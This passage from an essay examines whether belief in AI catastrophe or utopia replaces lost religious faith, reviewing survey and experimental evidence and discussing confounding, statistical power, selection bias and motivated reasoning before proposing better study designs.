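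The first of their five main studies combined figures on industrial robots with survey answers from about two million people in 68 countries between 2006 and 2019. The share of people who called religion important in daily life fell by about 3 percent per decade in countries with many robots (one standard deviation above the average), but hardly changed in countries with few. The relationship held after controlling for national wealth, population, mobile phones, access to electricity and attitudes to matters such as divorce and abortion.

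The second study found a similar pattern in 110 American metropolitan areas. Religion became about 3 percent less important per decade in the areas where the number of robots grew fastest, with no clear change where it grew slowest. Income, unemployment, population and how often residents moved house did not explain the difference. But areas with faster robot growth were no less religious overall, and people in a city with new factory robots may never see one. Something else, such as an influx of younger workers, could have caused both trends.

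Data on individuals avoid some of these problems. For their third study, Jackson and colleagues used a New Zealand survey that followed people from 2009 to 2020, with 69,021 taking part at least once. They estimated each person's exposure to AI from how important programming was in their occupation. Each standard deviation increase in exposure was associated with 45 percent lower odds of believing in God. For someone with an even chance of believing, that would lower the probability to about 35 percent. The association remained after they controlled for age, gender, income, political conservatism and how much biology, chemistry, mathematics or medicine the job involved.

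That figure compares different people, and secular people may be more likely to choose programming. Comparing the same people at different times gives a much smaller effect. Among the 5,542 who took part at least six times, the odds of believing in God were only about 2 percent lower for each unit of extra exposure, though the result was statistically significant. This is some of the better evidence that the work itself slightly weakens belief. But programming is a poor proxy for working with AI in those years, because a web developer might have written code all day without using AI.

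The fourth study took place in an Indonesian food factory that was introducing AI. Its 238 participants, most of them Muslim, reported how often they had dealt with AI during one week and how important religion was to them the next. Those who had dealt with AI more often tended to be less religious (a correlation of −0.24), and the link remained after the researchers accounted for answers about religion from the first week. However, the questions about religion differed between the two weeks, so the researchers could not show directly whether anyone had become less religious, and two weeks is a very short time for religious belief to change.

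In the final experiment, 1,371 people read about three advances in either AI or other science, then said whether each one strengthened their religious conviction or made them feel closer to God. Ratings were 0.71 points lower on a seven-point scale for the AI advances. However, the science group read about things like photosynthesis, in which a believer may well see God's handiwork. No group read about something neutral, so the difference could have arisen because the science topics strengthened faith, without AI weakening it.

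Taken at face value, these results show technology taking over some practical uses of religion. They do not show that people replaced a hope of heaven with a hope of uploading, because no one in the five studies said whether AI would save humanity or destroy it. A farmer who checks a forecast instead of praying for rain has found another way to deal with the weather, and may have no opinion about superintelligence. Jackson and colleagues also suggest that religion might survive automation as a source of moral guidance and purpose, which are among the needs that critics say AI belief now meets in place of religion.

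An additional study by the team, of 76 business executives, measured something closer to a belief about AI. After a day-long seminar on AI, the executives were more inclined to think that automation gives humans "superhuman" abilities and allows them to break laws of nature. Hearing about the technology for a day raised their opinion of its powers, so the change did not require a prior loss of faith.

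The New Zealand figures matter most for communities devoted to AI risk. Many members of these communities work in computing, and people in programming jobs are less likely to believe in God than others of similar age, income and politics.

### After leaving a religion

The substitution hypothesis is partly about what happens to people after they lose their faith. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* describes interviews with young people who had left the Church and a separate study that followed adolescents over time. The interviewees were most anxious at first, when they feared divine punishment, rejection by other people and the loss of a spiritual foundation. Later, their anxiety gave way to indifference. The second study also found a link between leaving and anxiety, but only among adolescents for whom religion had been very important, and the link weakened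 over time.

This supports the idea that losing a religion can leave a "dark hole", at least for the devout, but it also suggests that the distress tends to fade. If so, a new belief could relieve the most distress in the first months or years after the loss. Some of the adolescents may have become calmer because they found another belief, though one would not expect converts to be indifferent.

Leaving religion could also reduce a person's sense of meaning without making them anxious. According to PsyPost's *Mystical beliefs predict a meaningful life even without organized religion*, religious people reported the most meaning in life in both an American sample and a British one of 1,289 people. This fits the first step in the process that Routledge's team proposed. But it does not show that leaving religion reduces meaning, since people who found little meaning in religion may be the most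 likely to leave.

National trends provide a rougher test. If people who give up religion usually adopt something similar, other supernatural beliefs should spread as a country becomes more secular. Hoogeveen, Borsboom and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, surveyed 2,534 Dutch adults in 2023 and compared their answers with a survey from 1985. Most paranormal beliefs became less common as the country secularised. About 40 percent of people believed in dowsing and in healing by the laying on of hands in 1985, but fewer than 20 percent did in 2023. Belief in contact with aliens roughly doubled, as Routledge's hypothesis would predict, but from only 4 percent, and belief in gnomes and elves also roughly doubled.

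Dutch people who described themselves as neither religious nor spiritual believed least in the paranormal, averaging 1.48 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who were religious but not spiritual averaged 1.77, those who were both averaged 2.25, and those who were spiritual but not religious averaged 2.45. Most people without religion therefore seem not to have replaced it with paranormal belief. A substitute would be easiest to find among the spiritual but not religious, who may include people who left a church but kept an interest in what lies beyond the material world. Similarly, in the Clearer Thinking survey, spirituality was associated with worry about superintelligence but religiosity was not. The atheist programmers whom critics usually have in mind are more likely to be neither religious nor spiritual.

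## What a correlation would and would not show

Suppose a large survey found that people without religion were more likely than religious people to expect an AI catastrophe. The survey would not establish any of three separate conclusions that readers might draw: that the belief goes together with an unmet need, that the need causes the belief, or that the belief is mistaken.

Famous examples are even weaker evidence. The blog post *AI doomerism might actually be a form of end-of-history illusion* (2023) responds to suggestions that people who fear AI tend to come from one part of the religious spectrum. Its author thinks this link only appears to exist because of a few high-profile cases.

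### A gap that religion did not cause

A hypothetical town has 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 work in technology. Seventy percent of the technology workers are nonreligious, and 20 percent expect an AI catastrophe. Among the other 9,000 people, 30 percent are nonreligious and 5 percent expect a catastrophe. Within each group, religious and nonreligious people are equally likely to expect a catastrophe.

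| Who expects a catastrophe | Nonreligious | Religious |
|---|---|---|
| Technology workers | 140 of 700 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Everyone else | 135 of 2,700 (5%) | 315 of 6,300 (5%) |
| Whole town | 275 of 3,400 (8.1%) | 375 of 6,600 (5.7%) |

In the town as a whole, nonreligious people are about 42 percent more likely than religious people to expect a catastrophe. If these people were a random sample of a large country, the gap would be far too big to be due to chance. But no one in the town believes anything about AI because they lost their religion. The gap exists because technology workers are four times as likely as other residents to expect a catastrophe, and they make up 21 percent of the nonreligious people but less than 5 percent of the religious ones.

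Work in technology is a confounder in this example, a third factor that influences both things and so creates a correlation between them. A confounder can also hide a correlation. Women tend to be more religious than men, and in several American surveys they were more worried about AI. If some nonreligious people turned to AI fears as a substitute for religion, a survey that ignored gender might not show this effect, because the religious group would contain more women.

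Researchers can deal with a confounder by comparing people who are alike in that respect, as in the first two rows of the table. But they can also adjust for too much. Some people might lose their faith, look for a new purpose, find it in a technology job and come to expect a catastrophe because of what they hear there. For them, the job is a step in the process that critics describe, and comparing only people with the same job would remove the effect the researchers were looking for. Researchers can't tell from the correlations alone whether a job is a confounder or a step in the process. They also need to know whether people lost their faith before or after they took the job.

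### A real effect that a survey misses

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a survey without a significant difference that nobody replaces religion with belief about AI. Suppose that 5 percent of religious people expect a catastrophe and that substitution raises the share among nonreligious people to 6 percent. Researchers usually want 80 percent power, meaning that the survey would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

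n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 percent threshold for significance and 0.84 to 80 percent power. With shares of 5 and 6 percent, the answer is about 8,150 people per group. A random sample would have to be larger still, because the groups would be unequal. If 28 percent of people have no religion, as PRRI found in the United States, the survey needs about 21,000 people altogether.

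An ordinary poll with 500 people in each group would have roughly one chance in ten of detecting the difference. Even if it found 5 percent in both groups, the confidence interval for the difference would extend 2.7 points in either direction, so the result would be very weak evidence against substitution. The missed effect would still matter, because one in six nonreligious believers would believe because of substitution.

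A null result can still refute a claim that the effect is large. If having no religion doubled the share of believers from 5 to 10 percent, a survey would need only about 430 people per group to have the same power. Critics who say that AI belief is a religion for atheists seem to mean an effect of about that size, but they rarely give a figure. Without one, nobody can tell whether a survey was large enough to test their claim.

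### Which came first

Even if a correlation remains after every reasonable adjustment, critics may have the causation backwards, because expecting an AI utopia or catastrophe could change people's faith or sense of meaning. Reverse causation could also hide substitution. If fear of AI sent some people back to church, religious people as a group would look more worried, even if losing religion had made others worry. The direction of causation is also uncertain in the link that Field found between AI experts' concern and their knowledge of safety arguments.

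Asking people when they lost their faith and when they first worried about AI would help a little to show which came first. But memory is unreliable, and people tend to make their pasts more coherent when they recount them. Loss of faith can also take years. A woman who dates it to the Sunday she stopped going to church may have been doubting God and reading about superintelligence since she was a student.

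### Who joins a community

Comparisons inside a community can mislead even when the survey is large and the answers are honest. Imagine 10,000 programmers, half of them nonreligious. One in ten worries about AI, and religion makes no difference to who worries. A forum about AI risk with a strongly secular culture then attracts different shares of each group:

| Programmers | Number | Share who join | Members |
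|---|---|---|---|
| Nonreligious, worried | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| Nonreligious, not worried | 4,500 | 10% | 450 |
| Religious, worried | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| Religious, not worried | 4,500 | 1% | 45 |

Two patterns in the forum arise entirely from who joined. A religious programmer has little reason to put up with the forum's culture unless AI worries them, while a secular one may join for the company. As a result, three quarters of the forum's worried members are nonreligious, compared with half of all worried programmers, and a critic might conclude that they are filling a gap left by religion. But 53 percent of the forum's religious members are worried, compared with only 25 percent of its nonreligious members, which suggests the opposite conclusion, that religion makes people afraid of AI.

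To avoid this, researchers have to recruit from the population that members come from, including people who never joined. Surveying more members would only measure the misleading pattern more precisely.

### Mood, worry, probability and action

Researchers who say they have measured belief in an AI catastrophe may have measured a mood, a worry, an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, or a willingness to act. Psychological needs may not affect all four equally.

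Torres (2026), in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, uses "existential mood" to mean a public mood that arises from shared assumptions about human extinction, such as whether it is possible, how probable it is and how soon it could happen. The title comes from a political scientist's reply when Torres asked him, in about 2017, how he was. Someone who feels this way might agree with any gloomy statement about AI in a questionnaire without ever having considered how likely a catastrophe is.

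Worry about AI is more specific than general mood, but it is often about something other than extinction. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55 percent of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives. Travis M. found that 43 percent were more concerned for society than for themselves, while 2.4 percent were more concerned for themselves. An AI that killed everyone would kill the participant too, so most people were probably thinking of dangers that would mainly affect others, such as scams or lost jobs.

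A stated probability comes closest to the belief critics discuss, but "50 percent" can mean an even chance to one person and "I have no idea" to another. The question also has to specify what counts as doom and by what date.

What people do is a check on all these answers. Neil Levy's *Dreaming of the End of the World* argues that many people enjoy predictions of doom much as they enjoy films, without really believing them. In May 2012 an Ipsos poll found that one person in seven worldwide thought the end of the world was near, and 8 percent named that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of these people seem to have lost sleep over it or taken out large loans they never expected to repay. Levy, a philosopher, contrasts them with climate scientists, some of whom are anxious about the future or have decided not to have children. He thinks it is probably too soon to judge whether the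 experts who fear AI are true believers responding to good evidence.

Whether people sincerely hold the belief matters for substitution, because a belief held for entertainment could hardly meet many of the needs that religion meets. But behaviour is an imperfect test of belief in AI catastrophe. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent still has, by their own estimate, a 90 percent chance of needing a pension, and so has good reason to keep paying into one. People who campaign or change careers may be more convinced than those who don't, or may have more money and free time.

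Unreliable measurement also distorts correlations in a predictable way. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. If a meaning scale has a reliability of 0.80 and a short set of questions about catastrophe has one of 0.65, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as about 0.22. When the poorly measured factor is a confounder, the error favours the critics, because adjusting for a crude measure of general anxiety removes only part of anxiety's influence, and some of what remains may look like the effect of a missing sense of meaning.

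### A theory that fits every result

Rensin (2026), in *We Want AI to Kill Us All*, offers an extreme example of a psychological explanation that no survey could contradict. Rensin thinks people want AI to kill humanity, though it probably won't. Rensin compares those who deny wanting this and promise to slow AI down to a drinker swearing off alcohol, sincere but powerless against an old fantasy. If people who look forward to the end want it, and people who dread it secretly want it too, any survey answer would fit the explanation. Rensin's piece is a literary essay, not a study, but a study that used the same reasoning couldn't test its claim.

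In research on AI belief, the danger of mistakenly counting opposite results as support for substitution is greatest with anxiety. A defender of substitution can explain calm believers one way and anxious believers another, and either explanation may be correct.

A result and its opposite cannot both support the same theory. Suppose the substitution theory gives a 90 percent chance that believers will be calmer than similar people who don't share the belief, while a rival theory gives a 30 percent chance. If believers do turn out calmer, the odds in favour of substitution over its rival triple (90 to 30). If they don't, the odds fall to a seventh of what they were, because substitution gave that result a 10 percent chance and its rival gave it 70. The chances a theory assigns to the possible results must add up to 100 percent, so if one result would raise its odds against a rival, another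 must lower them. If a theorist won't say which result is more likely, neither result can count as support for the theory.

### From motive to truth

Even if better studies showed that a need for meaning leads people to expect an AI catastrophe, the expectation could still be correct, because what AI will do does not depend on why people worry about it. Sigmund Freud called religious belief an illusion, meaning a belief derived from wishes. The philosopher Jonathan Lear points out that such a belief can be true. The problem is that believers think they are responding to the world when an unconscious wish sustains their belief.

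The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, applied similar reasoning to AI. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski had argued in a talk that people who take superintelligence seriously end up in something like a religion. MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) accepts that people should be wary of ideas that play to their biases. But it argues that religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and people can tell that medicine works only by looking at the arguments and results. Similarly, someone who bet against the Wright brothers because many people had wrongly believed they could fly would have lost.

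Learning that someone has a motive for making a forecast can remove a reason to believe it, without giving a reason to believe the opposite. A newspaper reader might put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent, then raise it to 15 percent after hearing that a well-known researcher is terrified. If the reader then learns that the researcher would have been terrified whatever the evidence, the estimate should return to 5 percent rather than fall to zero, because the researcher's fear is not evidence either way.

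Motives can still matter a good deal to how much confidence a belief deserves. In *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, Worsnip gives the example of a billionaire who becomes convinced that income tax is theft. The billionaire is sincere and has sophisticated arguments, but the belief is so convenient that it probably comes from motivated reasoning, in which a wish to believe something affects which evidence people look for and how much weight they give it. Such reasoning tends to make people more confident than their evidence justifies. Anyone who notices that their own belief is this convenient should therefore become less confident of it, though they need not abandon it. Worsnip thus denies that questioning people's motives is always a "genetic fallacy", the supposed error of judging a belief by its origin.

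One objection is that people should just check the arguments. MIRI makes a version of it, saying that someone who has heard good arguments for an odd idea no longer needs to give much weight to how odd its supporters seem. Worsnip answers that motivated reasoning feels like following the evidence, so the same bias can affect how people check the arguments. Outsiders may not be able to correct the bias either, because nobody can say exactly how much weight each consideration deserves.

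This answer is strongest where there is little to check a belief against, and MIRI concedes that people thinking about existential risks have to "rely particularly heavily on abstract argument". A believer with a strong need for the conclusion should therefore trust their own p(doom) less than their measurement of a model's error rate. How much less they trust it should vary across the parts of the argument, because researchers can test whether today's AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, but can't safely test whether a far more capable system would kill everyone.

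The discount should also be larger for belief in AI utopia than for belief in AI catastrophe. Worsnip distinguishes beliefs that would be convenient if true from beliefs that are comfortable to hold. The belief that AI will end death is both. Nobody would benefit from extinction, so critics have to show that expecting it is comfortable in some other way, perhaps because it makes the believer feel important. That is harder to show given surveys in which people who fear AI are more distressed than others.

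A need can also influence a belief without giving any reason to doubt it. Worsnip discusses a philosopher, Roger White, who would not have known that David Hume was born in 1711 if he had never studied philosophy. White's choice of subject has no bearing on when Hume was born, but it gives him no reason to doubt the date. Similarly, if someone goes to a lecture on AI because they are lonely, their loneliness is a reason to doubt the belief they form there only if it also affects how they judge the arguments.

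Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, says that before discounting someone's opinion as biased, a critic needs reason to think that some factor tends to bias judgements on the subject and that it applies to this person. The critic must also have looked properly for anything that might counteract it. A father who thinks his son played best in a music contest is probably biased, unless he is a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. To discount a researcher's forecast about AI, a critic would need evidence that a need for meaning distorts such forecasts and that this researcher has that need. The critic would also have to consider whether something offsets it, such as colleagues who attack weak arguments.

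Critics are poorly placed to make this judgement about people they disagree with. Ballantyne reviews research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see bias more readily in others than in themselves. In one experiment, students who disagreed with the American president's decision to invade Iraq thought he was more biased by self-interest than students who agreed with it did. People usually judge their own bias by introspection, which doesn't reveal most biases. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot short of oxygen at high altitude, whose reasoning seems good to the pilot even when it is bad.

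Dismissing a danger can be comforting too. Worsnip mentions people who oppose large-scale government intervention and deny that climate change is a catastrophe, which spares them a choice between two things they would hate. Someone who has spent a career building AI, or who has just had a child, has an equally strong reason to hope that the warnings are wrong. Ball complains that journalists have shown little interest in where claims of AI extinction come from. The complaint is reasonable, since the people making those claims ask for the public's trust, but those who say there is nothing to fear should face the same scrutiny. Motives could then lower confidence in both sides' judgement, but deciding whose motives were worse would not settle whether the warnings are right.

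Learning that a need may have shaped a belief can also be worrying without being enough reason to give up the belief. Yarandi, in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls these "gray cases" and argues that they can give a person a practical reason to address the worry. Someone who fears AI could, for example, ask a well-informed person with no stake in the answer to look for the weakest step in the argument.

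### Studies that would decide the matter

The best test of substitution would be to follow religious people for years, starting before any of them lose their faith. Each year, researchers would ask about belief in God, attendance, loneliness, anxiety, presence of meaning, search for meaning, p(doom) and hopes that AI will end disease or death. If the hypothesis is right, people who lose their faith should first begin searching for meaning and then become more convinced of AI catastrophe or utopia than similar people who keep their faith. If their views on AI change before they lose their faith, reverse causation is more likely.

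Such a panel need not be enormous if it measures changes in p(doom) rather than counting believers. Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and each person's answers before and after correlate at 0.7. To have 80 percent power to detect a rise five points larger among people who lost their faith than among those who kept it, the study would need about 240 people in each group. If 1 percent of participants lost their faith each year, a panel of 10,000 religious people would include enough who had lost it within three years. Many of them would be students who left home, stopped going to church and learned about AI in the same year, so researchers should compare them with students who started university at the same time and remained religious.

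Sudden bursts of news would make the panel more useful. After warnings like those of September 2026, researchers could check whether p(doom) rose more among people who had already said they were lonely or searching for meaning. The news would reach panel members for reasons unrelated to their state of mind, though lonely people might spend more time reading it.

Researchers could use comparison groups to account for differences in upbringing and occupation. They could match members of AI risk communities with similar people who had never joined, or compare siblings who grew up in the same church. If the sibling who left the church usually had a higher p(doom) than the one who stayed, differences between families could not be the reason. A more questioning temperament could still explain both leaving the church and having a higher p(doom).

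An experiment is needed to show that a need can cause the belief. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either a text that threatens their sense of meaning or an equally unpleasant text that does not, and then ask for their p(doom). With the same standard deviation, detecting a five-point difference would take about 390 people per group. Testing whether the threat changes p(doom) by five points more in nonreligious people than in religious ones would take about 3,100 people in total, even if half were religious. Asking participants to estimate the risk from asteroids and pandemics as well would show whether any effect is specific to AI.

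Preregistration would be essential because researchers could compare so many needs and beliefs. If they run 20 independent tests for relationships that don't exist, they have a 64 percent chance of getting at least one statistically significant result. They should therefore name one main outcome in advance.

None of these studies would show whether the belief brings relief. Researchers could test this with a course on AI risk that has more applicants than places. They would admit half the applicants by lottery, ask the rest to wait six months, and measure everyone's p(doom), fear of death, loneliness and sense of meaning at the start, at the end and some months later. Because everyone applied and a lottery decided who got in, the two groups' earlier motives should be the same on average. Some students could take the course alone online and others in weekly groups. If only those in groups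 felt better, the company of other students would be a more likely cause than the belief. If p(doom) and fear of death both rose, the course would have produced the belief without the comfort that critics say the belief provides.
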